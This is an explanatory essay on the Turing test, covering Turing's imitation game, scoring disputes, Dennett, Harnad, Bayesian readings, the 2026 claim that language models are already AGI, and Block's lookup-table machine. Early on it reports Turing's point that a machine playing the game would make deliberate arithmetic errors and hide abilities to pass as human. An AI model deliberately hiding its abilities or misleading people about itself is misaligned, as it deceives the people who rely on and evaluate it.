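# The Turing test and the "God in a box" image: what behaviour can show about machine intelligence, and what anthropomorphism does to AI forecasts

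## What Turing proposed, and what "God in a box" means

The Turing test is a way of judging machine intelligence by conversation. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to work out which is which. The computer does well if the interrogator often gets it wrong. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the test in 1950 and called it the "imitation game". It is a behavioural test, which means that a system is judged only by what it outputs or does, not by how it works inside. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued ever since about whether any such test can establish that a machine is intelligent.

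Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have made the argument a practical one. A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that are adjusted gradually during training. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Because these models learn from what people have written, their output reads like something a person wrote, and users have to decide what that resemblance shows. Some users see a person in the machine, while others see an all-knowing mind that sits in a container and answers questions, a picture called "God in a box".

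### The game in the 1950 paper

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if "machine" and "think" were defined simply by common usage, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He proposed replacing the question with a closely related one in clearer words, which he presented through a parlour game.

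A man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex play the game. C sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and must decide which is the man and which is the woman. A and B type their answers, ideally over a teleprinter link, so that C cannot judge by their voices. The man tries to make C choose wrongly. If C asks about the length of X's hair, he may reply that it is shingled, a woman's cut of the period, with strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help C, probably by telling the truth. Insisting that she is the woman does little good, because the man can type the same words.

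Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part, and whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as when a man and a woman play. He wrote that these questions "replace our original, 'Can machines think?'"

That comparison sets a standard of success that later accounts often drop. Turing asked whether the machine does as well as a man who pretends to be a woman, so an experimenter would have to run the man-and-woman game too and count the errors. He did not set a fixed rate of deception here, such as half the time or a third of the time. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers as *The Essential Turing* (2004), argues that the man-and-woman game is part of the scoring, against Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who had dismissed it as a red herring.

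The text-only channel hides voices and also separates a person's physical capacities from the intellectual ones, which were all Turing wanted to count. He wrote that we should not penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Almost any subject can be raised through the channel. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the respondent declines, saying he never could write poetry), a simple chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The respondent takes about thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105,621, but the correct total is 105,721. Turing doesn't mention the error there, but later in the paper he explains that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away. To do well, a machine must resemble a human being,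 weaknesses included, and hide any ability that is too good to pass as human.

Turing allowed only digital computers in the game, and he asked about "imaginable computers", not the ones that existed in 1950. He could restrict the game this way because digital computers are universal, meaning that a single one with enough storage, enough speed and the right programme can reproduce the behaviour of any machine that moves between a finite number of distinct states. He therefore needed to ask only whether one computer, suitably enlarged and programmed, could play A's part satisfactorily, "the part of B being taken by a man".

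Those last words reflect one side of a long dispute over whom the machine must imitate. Turing first introduces the machine as a replacement for a man whose task is to pass for a woman, and he mentions no change in the task. Commentators such as S. G. Sterrett and S. Traiger have therefore suggested that the machine must impersonate a woman. But eight pages later the other hidden player is a man, which makes no sense if the interrogator is looking for a woman. Copeland also cites a 1951 talk in which Turing spoke of programming a machine to "imitate a brain", with no mention of sex, and a 1952 statement that the machine has to pretend to be a man. Copeland concludes that Turing probably did not intend a woman-imitation test, and the texts support him, although the opening pages allow the literal reading. Almost everyone since has played the game with a machine that tries to pass for a human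 being of either sex.

### The prediction and the scoring

After setting out the game, Turing said he believed that in about fifty years programmers would have computers playing it so well that the average interrogator, given five minutes to ask questions, "will not have more than 70 per cent chance" of telling correctly which player is which. The interrogator would therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time. Copeland notes that some commentators have reported this backwards, saying the machine would deceive people 70% of the time. The computers would have a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or some 125 megabytes, roughly 6,000 times the capacity Turing gave for the machine then running at Manchester. He also predicted that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

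The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage, the five minutes and the number of exchanges as adjustable settings. Turing chose their values to make a forecast, and they don't define the test. Whether his forecast for the year 2000 came true therefore doesn't show whether the test is any good.

Because the test is so flexible, nobody knows exactly what counts as a pass. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing did not specify the game's length or the number of rounds, and writers have since scored it in at least three ways. Some use Turing's forecast as the pass mark, so the machine passes if interrogators make the wrong identification at least 30% of the time. Others require the machine to do better than chance, which means a win rate (the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human) above 50%. Still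 others compare the machine with the man who poses as a woman in Turing's original game. The choice can decide whether a machine passes. One with a win rate of 35% passes by the forecast, fails by the chance rule, and passes by the original comparison only if men posing as women deceive the interrogator no more often than that.

### From chess to a radio jury

Turing returned to the idea several times and changed it as he went. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the game was chess. A weak player plays against an opponent in another room, who is either a second weak player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a person follows by hand. Turing wrote that the first player may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he is playing. Turing had tried a rougher version of the experiment himself.

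In the same report, Turing calls intelligence an "emotional concept". He argues that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One observer may see intelligence where another, who has found out the rules behind the behaviour, sees none. This is an odd view for the inventor of an intelligence test, and it has given later readers reason to doubt that he meant the game to detect a hidden property.

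In January 1952 the BBC broadcast a discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In the version of the test Turing described there, a jury replaces the single interrogator. The jurors must not be experts on machines, and they may ask or assert anything they like. The machine must fool "a considerable proportion" of them, and it may use tricks such as waiting before it answers or making spelling mistakes. Each juror judges many times and faces one hidden partner at a time. The partner is sometimes a man because otherwise, Turing pointed out, jurors could answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

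In the three-party test of 1950, the interrogator compares a human and a machine side by side, while in the two-party version of 1952 the interrogator talks to one partner and judges whether it is a human or a machine. Copeland prefers the older form because suspicious judges in a two-party test can make the machine less likely to pass. At a competition at Dartmouth College in January 2000, judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human.

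Newman asked how long it would be before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. "At least 100 years", said Turing. His 1950 estimate of fifty years was for a different standard, in which an average interrogator would have five minutes and still be right up to 70% of the time, so the longer estimate isn't necessarily a retreat. Copeland takes it to concern a more substantial kind of success.

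### How the game became an examination

Later writers simplified Turing's proposal. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that James Newman (not the Newman of the broadcast) reprinted the paper in a 1956 anthology and, without saying so, retitled it "Can a Machine Think?", the question Turing had wanted to replace. In the same year, the computer scientists Claude Shannon and John McCarthy presented the game as a definition of thinking, under which a machine thinks if it can deceive a human questioner for a reasonable time. In 1991, the New York businessman Hugh Loebner started an annual competition that offered $100,000 for the first program to pass and $2,000 a year for the best effort. In 2014, a chatbot named Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges at one event, and some people claimed it had "passed the Turing Test", which is true only if Turing's 1950 forecast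 is treated as a pass mark.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says people also use "Turing test" for behavioural tests of mind in general, and for the thesis that certain behaviour logically guarantees a mind. An argument against that thesis may not apply to Turing's own proposal.

### Four claims about passing

Much of the disagreement over the test comes from confusing four claims. The first is that passing is necessary for intelligence, so anything that fails is not intelligent. The second is that passing is sufficient, so anything that passes is intelligent. The third, more modest claim is that passing is evidence of intelligence that other facts might outweigh. The fourth is that the question of whether a machine can pass should replace the question of whether it is intelligent.

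Turing explicitly rejected the idea that a machine must pass his test to count as thinking. He asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a machine cannot think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. An interrogator could expose it with a single question but would learn nothing about how well it thinks. Critics who object that only minds like ours can pass the test are attacking a claim Turing did not make.

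Turing did present his test as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, though with some unease. He called that question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but in the paragraph before he had granted that he could not drop it altogether, since opinions would differ on whether the substitution was fair. By 1952 he had softened further. He called machines that would pass "Grade A" machines to avoid begging the question, and said that whether machines could pass was not the same as whether they think, only "near enough for our present purpose".

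It is less clear whether Turing thought that passing was sufficient for thinking. He twice called the game a criterion, once specifically for "thinking", and a criterion that a machine could meet without thinking would be a poor one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accordingly reads him as offering a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. Copeland agrees but limits the claim to the actual world. He reads Turing as claiming that any real machine that plays the game satisfactorily thinks, but not that this follows from the meaning of "thinks", as "unmarried" follows from "bachelor". Turing said in the broadcast that he did not want to define thinking. If Copeland is right, an imaginary machine that passes by some unintelligent trick would refute the definition that Shannon and McCarthy attributed to Turing, but not the working criterion he proposed. The New Atlantis objects that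 Turing asserts, without argument, that success would justify the verdict "it thinks". That is a fair criticism of the opening pages, which introduce the game.

The claim that passing the test is evidence of intelligence comes largely from sympathetic readers of Turing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a machine that can hold its own in conversation gives us "good grounds" to suppose that it has intelligence of our kind. James Moor argued similarly in 1976. Turing does not say this when he introduces the game, but he comes close in his reply to the argument from consciousness, where he compares the game to an oral examination that teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands a subject or has learnt it parrot fashion. An examiner can have good reason to pass a candidate and still be mistaken. The evidential reading also fits a tension that Shieber (2008) describes in *The Turing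 Test as Interactive Proof*. Philosophers mostly regard the test as hopelessly flawed as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet if a machine really passed a full version, denying it intelligence would seem mere orneriness.

These claims are not all consistent. If "Can machines think?" is meaningless, nothing can establish the answer "yes" or even count as evidence for it. A reader has to either take "meaningless" less than literally or give up the idea that passing the test establishes thinking. The milder 1952 wording supports the first option. On that reading, Turing thought the old question was too vague to argue about and offered a more precise one that keeps most of what people wanted to know.

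### Reading a mind into a machine

Another interpretation, which the Open Encyclopedia presents alongside Moor's, focuses on the interrogator. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot starts from Turing's 1948 description of intelligence as an "emotional concept" and concludes that, for Turing, a machine thinks if we respond to it as a thinking thing under the conditions of the game. But people also respond this way to many things that do not think.

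The word for this habit is anthropomorphism, which Daniel and Gushi define as the attribution of human traits to non-human entities. In disputes about AI, the word usually implies that someone has wrongly credited a machine with human mental traits, such as wishes, feelings or a sense of self, without adequate evidence. People often say, harmlessly, that a computer is "trying" to do something or "wants" a password, and most of them know that they are speaking figuratively. They go wrong when they draw conclusions from the figure of speech, for instance by expecting a program to resent an insult because its messages sound friendly or hurt. The opposite mistake, anthropocentric bias, is to deny that a machine has an ability because it does not exercise it as a human would. Turing warned against this in the objection he called "very strong".

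The God-in-a-box image presents advanced AI as a single all-knowing, all-powerful mind that its makers keep in a container and people consult. Some writers use only part of this image. The MIT Press Reader's *A Demon in a Box* compares AI to the dybbuk box, a supposedly haunted cabinet whose seller later admitted a hoax, and emphasizes what might get out. The anthropologist Webb Keane and his co-author Scott Shapiro emphasize the knowledge. They suggest that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, can look divine because it has no body, nobody can fully explain its answers, and it draws on more information than any human could know, even if it falls short of omniscience. Some people already consult chatbots as if they were divine. The University of Michigan's *Are you there, AI?* (2023), an interview with Keane, discusses "godbots", which answer moral questions on the basis of religious texts.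 A related but more modest idea is the oracle AI, a hypothetical system, usually far more capable than any human, that acts only by answering questions. It need not be all-knowing or have wishes of its own. Like the machine in Turing's game, it would answer questions from out of sight, but it would have no reason to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic because it wouldn't need to pass as human.

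## The case that behaviour is enough

Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so people credit others with minds because of what they say and do. Defenders of behavioural tests argue that a machine that says and does the same things should not have to meet a stricter standard. Turing made this argument in 1950 in reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who later joined him in the BBC discussion. In a 1949 lecture, Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write poetry or music "because of thoughts and emotions felt", not by arranging symbols by chance, and knew that it had written the work. He thought no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused.

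### Turing's reply to Jefferson

Turing answered that this demand, taken to its extreme, would also prevent us from being sure that other people think. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that a man thinks is to be that man. Turing granted that this might be the most logical view, but said that people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing about it. He expected that most people who pressed Jefferson's objection would give it up rather than accept that they couldn't be sure anyone else thinks.

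Turing called the extreme view solipsism, but the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thinks this was the wrong word. In *The Annotation Game*, Harnad (2008) points out that a solipsist believes nothing exists except himself, whereas Turing was describing the problem of other minds, which is that I can't be certain anyone but me has a mind. The correction doesn't change Turing's conclusion. We don't worry about whether other people have minds, because they behave as we do, and Harnad holds that we have no more or less reason to worry about anything else whose behaviour we can't tell apart from a human's.

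According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing would have been satisfied with agreement that we might have as much reason to suppose that machines think as that other people do. He did not claim to have a proof. He acknowledged that there is some mystery about consciousness, but said that nobody needs to solve it before asking how well a machine can play the imitation game. Harnad is blunter about the limits of the method. He accepts that a test can show what a candidate can do, but says that only the candidate could tell whether it feels anything while doing it.

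Turing compared the game to an oral examination and gave a sample, about a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate says it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the candidate objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the candidate replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one like Christmas. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signals of feeling as "an easy contrivance". Turing thought the phrase suited a machine that plays a recording of someone reading a sonnet, and he doubted that Jefferson would apply it to one that could keep up answers like these.

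Turing also tried to explain why people resist the conclusion. They have seen thousands of machines, each ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and they infer that all machines must be like that. He noticed that describing how a machine might do something supposedly beyond it rarely changes anyone's mind, because the method must be mechanical and so strikes people as "rather base".

Shieber compares the two sides by asking whether intelligence is more like a cold or more like fluency in Italian. Someone can fake a cold by coughing without being infected. But someone who has talked for an hour in perfect Italian cannot be faking fluency, because fluency consists of speaking like that. Defenders of the Turing test think intelligence resembles fluency, while their opponents think it resembles a cold, in that the right behaviour could occur without the hidden cause, though they disagree about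 what that cause is. The other-minds argument doesn't settle this, because it shows that we rely on behaviour when we judge people, and we usually judge whether someone has a cold in the same way.

### How much a conversation can test

A behavioural criterion is only as good as the behaviour it requires. In *Can Machines Think?* (2004, first published in 1985), the philosopher Daniel Dennett says that most people underestimate the size of the task in Turing's test "by orders of magnitude". The interrogator may raise any subject and follow up any answer, so a stock of ready phrases would not be enough to win, though it might seem enough if we picture the game as small talk.

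The four questions in the sonnet examination require knowledge of metre, what people find flattering, a character in Dickens, and the difference between a typical winter's day and an unusual one. The candidate must also combine this knowledge, because its last reply makes sense only as a defence of an earlier one. Nobody could list all such questions in advance, and a program prepared for the sonnet would still need to answer questions about plumbing or divorce if the interrogator raised them. Because the machine cannot predict which few topics the interrogator will choose from a vast number, good answers on those topics are evidence of how it would do on the rest.

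Dennett compared the Turing test with a quick test for whether a city is great. A visitor checks for a few demanding amenities, because a city that has them will almost certainly have much else that makes a city great. In *Turing Tests*, a mailing-list post about Dennett's essay, Firschein (1986) recommends the comparison for clarifying the test's role. The amenities don't define a great city, and a mayor could perhaps supply them and nothing else. The check works because nobody is likely to do that, and it would work less well if cities began competing to pass it.

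Dennett saw the Turing test as a "philosophical conversation-stopper", as he puts it in the passage Firschein quotes, rather than as a tool of scientific psychology. He thought the challenge was so hard that passing it should satisfy the sternest sceptic. Philosophers had instead used the test as an excuse to argue about definitions and imaginary counterexamples. *Turing's Brainchild*, an essay from SFI Press, likens the test to the net on a basketball hoop. Without a net, it can be hard to judge whether the ball went through, and with one, nobody can dispute it. But the net helps only when the players agree on the rules, and Turing left several of the test's rules unsettled.

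Dennett's defence applies to the unrestricted test, and he complained that weakened versions were widespread. He also thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass the unrestricted test. Supporters of today's chatbots therefore cannot use his argument to show that a chatbot thinks because it won a five-minute game. How much a game tests depends on its length and the interrogator's questions, and five minutes of questions about the weather and weekend plans test very little.

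### From conversation to everything a body can do

Harnad agrees that behaviour should decide the matter, but he thinks conversation tests too little of it. The text channel hides the players' looks, as Turing intended, but it also hides everything they can do apart from typing. Harnad finds no argument in the 1950 paper for that restriction. People can go outside and see whether the moon is visible, or dig up truffles and describe the search. He sorts the possible tests into five levels.

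| Level | What the machine must match |
|---|---|
| t0 | Human performance at a single task, such as chess |
| T2 | Everything a person can do by exchanging written messages |
| T3 | Everything a person can do in the world, including seeing, moving and handling things |
| T4 | All of T3, plus the internal structure and workings of a human being |
| T5 | A human being in every physical respect, down to the last molecule |

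Harnad argues that T3 is the test Turing intended or should have intended. T3 requires a real robot, because a simulated one does nothing in our world, just as even an exact simulation of an aeroplane does not fly. He sees no reason to insist on T4 or T5, because we succeed in reading other people's minds without relying on any knowledge of what they are made of. He admits that the border between T3 and T4 is fuzzy, and asks which side blushing belongs on.

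Harnad suspects that a machine without senses would fail even as a correspondent. It could not comment on family photographs enclosed with a letter, and it would know nothing of current events except what its pen friend described. Chatbots now accept photographs and search the web, so neither question would expose them. But Harnad had already observed that a computer able to process the pictures has sensors attached, and so is more than the bare digital computer Turing allowed. His remaining example is close questioning about the practical details of seeing, touching and moving. He thinks a digital computer alone is unlikely to do well at this, however much data its makers give it in advance.

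Harnad also raises the standard of success. He rejects a pass mark of 30% or 50%, likening it to the Gallup poll that Turing dismissed at the start of his paper. He requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a human to anyone who meets it, for a lifetime if necessary. He treats the test as a method for cognitive science, in which researchers try to find out how people do what they do by building something that can do it too. A device whose makers don't know why it works may be good engineering, but in his view it explains nothing about human thought.

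Such a test would be very hard to pass by trickery. But it would be of little use for judging whether a text-only system is intelligent, since failing T3 would show that the system lacks some human abilities, not that it lacks intelligence.

### Passing as evidence

The case for behaviour doesn't require a pass to guarantee intelligence. The philosopher James Moor treated a pass as inductive evidence, which makes a conclusion probable without ruling out error. In a passage from *An analysis of the turing test* (1976) that Shieber quotes, Moor explains that the game interests us because success might reveal a connection between what computers can do and our ordinary concept of thinking. In words quoted in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he says that passing a rigorous test would be "sufficient good evidence to infer that the machine was intelligent".

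Moor's reading differs from an operational definition, which equates a property with the result of a measurement, so that being intelligent simply means passing the test. Ned Block (1981), a leading critic of the test, objects in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that such a definition makes the test infallible by definition, so it becomes absurd to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent. Moor's reading escapes this particular criticism because it lets us ask whether a pass was misleading and look for other evidence.

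How good the evidence is can be worked out with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new information arrives. If I stands for "the machine is intelligent", then

P(I | pass) = P(pass | I) × P(I) ÷ [P(pass | I) × P(I) + P(pass | not I) × P(not I)].

P(I) is the prior, the probability of intelligence before the test. P(pass | I) is the chance that an intelligent machine passes. P(pass | not I) is the false-positive rate, the chance that an unintelligent machine passes. The result, P(I | pass), is the posterior.

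Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 machines are intelligent, a prior of 0.10, and that intelligent machines pass the test 80% of the time, so 80 of them pass. If unintelligent machines pass 1% of the time, 9 of the other 900 also pass, and the probability that a machine that passed is intelligent is 80 out of 89, or about 0.90. If unintelligent machines pass 40% of the time, 360 of them pass, and the probability falls to 80 out of 440, or about 0.18.

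| False-positive rate (invented) | Intelligent machines that pass | Unintelligent machines that pass | Probability that a passing machine is intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 0.47 |
| 40% | 80 | 360 | 0.18 |

The intelligent machines pass at the same rate in all three rows, and only the pass rate of the unintelligent ones changes. So the test's strength here depends mainly on how few unintelligent machines pass. Even if all 100 intelligent machines passed, the bottom figure would rise only from 0.18 to about 0.22.

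The prior matters too. A sceptic who starts at 0.01 instead of 0.10 would reach about 0.45 after a pass on the 1% test, but only about 0.02 after a pass on the 40% test. Two people who agree on what happened in the game can therefore still disagree about the machine, though a pass on a strict test raises both their estimates substantially.

Dennett's and Harnad's arguments can both be read as claims about the test's false-positive rate. A program with a few hundred prepared remarks might survive five minutes of chat, but it has almost no chance against an expert who can ask anything for a week, and even less if it must also do physical tasks such as looking for truffles. Shieber makes a similar point with random typing, which has a tiny chance of producing sensible replies throughout a whole game. Lengthening or repeating the test reduces that chance but doesn't eliminate it. Shieber accepts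 that passing cannot logically prove intelligence, but defends the test as very close to a statistical proof.

Repeating the test guards against luck, because random typing that succeeds once will almost certainly fail the next time. Repetition helps less when the machine passes each time because of the same weakness in the interrogators. A machine that wins because people trust a friendly tone will keep winning with every interrogator who shares that habit, so a thousand games may be little better evidence of its intelligence than ten.

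A harder problem is that nobody knows the real false-positive rate. Measuring it would require machines that are known to be unintelligent but can still make a serious attempt at the test, and people disagree about which machines those are. Estimates will range from near zero, for someone who thinks fluent conversation requires intelligence, to high, for someone who thinks today's chatbots converse fluently without it. Bayes' theorem shows how much this disagreement affects the conclusion but cannot resolve it.

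### The claim that current models already qualify

In February 2026 *Nature* published an invited comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that applied the behavioural argument to existing systems. It was written by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy. They answer yes, and say that current large language models already amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI vary widely, and theirs starts from a common informal one: a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

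According to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California, they require general intelligence to have both breadth, across fields such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, or strong performance within those fields. They don't require perfection or mastery of every subject, since no human has either, and they don't require a system to work like a human brain or exceed human ability. Chen thinks much of the debate confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

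They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think we can recognise clear cases without one. Humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at sums. Their method updates Turing's reply to Jefferson. In passages quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, they say that we judge whether other people understand by how they act, talk and solve problems, not by looking inside their heads. "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates", they write, and they say the same applies to artificial systems.

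The evidence comes in three levels of increasing difficulty. The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues say that the leading models already meet the first two levels. They don't require the third, because very few people reach it and we still consider everyone else generally intelligent.

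Their case depends less on the imitation game than Turing's did because it uses levels. A system might fool interrogators with charm and still be unable to solve a hard problem in chemistry. If a system solves many such problems, trickery is a less likely explanation, provided that the problems are new to the system and the scores can be trusted.

### Their answers to objections

In several of their replies, Chen and colleagues ask whether we would hold a person to the same standard. Critics point out that language models hallucinate, or state false things as if they were true. Chen and colleagues answer that people have false memories and cognitive biases and often assert their errors with confidence. Critics also note that models need vast amounts of text to learn what a child picks up from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level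 plays as well as one who took one.

The chess comparison works if intelligence means what a system can do now, but less well if it includes the ability to learn quickly in an unfamiliar situation, because then the number of examples needed is part of what we want to measure. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Elisa Freschi argues that the gap is too large to be just a difference in efficiency, and that the simplest explanation is that the baby recognises a pattern while the model relies on sheer quantity. Another reader, objecting to the reply about hallucinations, writes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, whereas a language model's mistakes are unpredictable. Researchers could test this claim because it is about behaviour.

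Other objections claim that language models lack something people have. One such thing is a model of the world, an inner representation of how things are and how they work. For Chen and colleagues, a system has a world model if it can say what would happen if circumstances were different, which it can show by answering questions. This is a behavioural test, so anyone who already doubts that right answers show understanding will not accept it. According to the "stochastic parrot" objection, language models only recombine patterns from their training text without understanding, and must therefore fail on truly new problems. Success on such problems would count against this version of the objection.

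Chen and colleagues suspect that people treat a body as necessary for intelligence only when the candidate is an AI. They say we would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for interacting with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Harnad had rejected this use of Hawking years earlier, writing that neither Hawking nor Helen Keller was a disembodied system that could only exchange messages. Hawking could see and hear, and he had moved about like other people early in his life. His case shows that a mind can keep its intelligence after the body has lost most of its movement. But the alien presumably has a body too, so neither example shows that a mind could acquire intelligence without ever having had one.

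The authors concede more about initiative. They write that current models don't form independent goals, and that even systems that carry out long programming tasks typically act only when a user starts them off. But they deny that intelligence requires autonomy, though they think autonomy matters for moral responsibility. Their example is the oracle at Delphi, the priestess whom the ancient Greeks consulted for prophecies, "understood as a system that produces accurate answers only when queried". They say such a system would be intelligent even though it never acted on its own initiative.

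It is hard to deny that a being that could answer any question accurately would be intelligent in some broad sense. But Will Conner, another contributor to the Daily Nous discussion, objects that the argument switches between "intelligence" and "general intelligence". Someone might reasonably hold that general intelligence includes forming new goals in unexpected situations and pursuing them flexibly, and the oracle gives that person no reason to change their mind. Conner makes a similar point about bodies. People who think intelligence requires a body often think so because an intelligent system has to respond to feedback from its surroundings, not because they think flesh is special.

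Daniel Story finds a related problem in the definition. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by comparison with what humans can do, yet when critics point to human movement and physical skill, they accuse those critics of anthropocentric bias. They could answer that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task, but then they would need to say which tasks are cognitive without just choosing those that language models can do. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to another shift, from "general intelligence" to the established term "artificial general intelligence", and concludes that the argument Chen and colleagues make is less of a problem than the question they set out to answer.

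### The objection from known origins

A better definition could answer most of these criticisms. A more basic one concerns the comparison between machines and other people, on which the whole case rests. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply that Nature published later in the year, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues treat humans and language models as two black boxes to be judged by their outputs, when only the human is one. We don't fully understand how the human mind produces behaviour, and we formed the concept of intelligence from the human case. Engineers, however, designed and built language models and know their operating principle, which is to predict pieces of text by statistical optimisation. Vannacci argues that this mechanism explains the models' behaviour, so there is no need to add intelligence to the explanation. To establish AGI, someone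 would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

Vannacci's standard is too strict, although he is right that we know things about the origin of language models that we don't know about the origin of human thought. Every machine works by some mechanism, and a complete description of that mechanism would account for everything the machine does, so no machine that its makers fully understood could qualify. He says that AGI is possible in principle, yet on his test we could recognise it only while we didn't know how it worked. The builders also probably don't have the explanation he credits them with. Knowing that training rewarded a model for predicting text doesn't explain how it solved a particular geometry problem. Bergen says of today's systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

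The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a stronger version in the Daily Nous discussion, one that doesn't depend on knowing the whole mechanism. He says that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are looking for the best explanation and should use everything we know. With a human being, that includes the fact that a human brain produced the behaviour without help from a phone. Similarly, a quick look is enough to tell that fruit in a grocery shop grew on a tree, but it would not be if we learned that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations and that some might be on the shelves. Maudlin concludes that treating a computer differently from a person who behaves similarly is sound reasoning, not bias.

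In the worked example, the false-positive rate depends on how a machine came about. Developers trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so we should expect human-sounding replies from them whether or not they are intelligent. The same replies would be far more surprising from an unintelligent creature that had never met a human being. The polite convention doesn't transfer automatically from people to machines, because we have evidence about people beyond their conversation.

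Defenders of behavioural tests can still answer Maudlin's argument. If a machine's origins make ordinary conversation weak evidence of intelligence, they can ask for behaviour that imitation of human writing would not be expected to produce, such as solutions to previously unsolved problems. When another reader asked Maudlin whether performance could ever be good enough by itself, he replied, "No, of course not", because a large enough table of stored answers could produce the same outputs with no intelligence at all. His fruit analogy does not support so strong a claim, since enough evidence from either tasting the fruit or cutting it open should persuade a shopper who distrusts its appearance. To hold that no amount of performance could ever suffice, Maudlin needs the separate claim that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers, and he uses the imaginary table to argue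 for it.

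## The case that the inner workings matter

The table of stored answers that Maudlin used against Chen and colleagues is older than language models. In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy presented Turing's game as a definition of thinking and described a flaw in that definition. In a passage that Shieber quotes, they say that a machine could in principle store an arbitrarily chosen response to every possible input. Such a machine would satisfy the definition but "does not reflect our usual intuitive concept of thinking". They concluded that a definition of thinking must take into account how a machine arrives at its responses. In 1981, Ned Block developed the idea into a full argument.

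### Block's machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* is named for two rival views of intelligence. Behaviourism holds that being intelligent consists in behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways. Psychologism, which Block defends, holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. By "intelligence" Block means the possession of thought or reason, not the quality that makes one person smarter than another.

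He begins by strengthening his opponents' position. If intelligence meant fooling an interrogator, it would depend on how gullible interrogators are, so he drops the interrogator. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that someone can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. Because an intelligent being might be paralysed or unwilling to talk, he requires only the capacity to reply sensibly. The resulting definition of intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". The usual objections to behaviourism are hard to apply to this definition. One is that a good actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is difficult to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being so.

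Block's argument against the definition goes like this:

1. If the definition is right, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks is intelligent.
2. A machine that only looks up stored replies could have that capacity.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The first premise only restates the definition. Block supports the second by pointing out that a person can type only so much in an hour and that English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A very large and clever team, with plenty of time and money, could list them all and keep those in which one party always makes sense. The team might make the replies convincing by writing them all in the character of Block's Aunt Bertha.

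The machine stores the finished list. When the interrogator types a remark, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second line, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth line of one of them. It continues this way until the hour is up. A longer test would need a longer list but no new method. Philosophers now call the machine Blockhead, though Block did not use that name in the paper.

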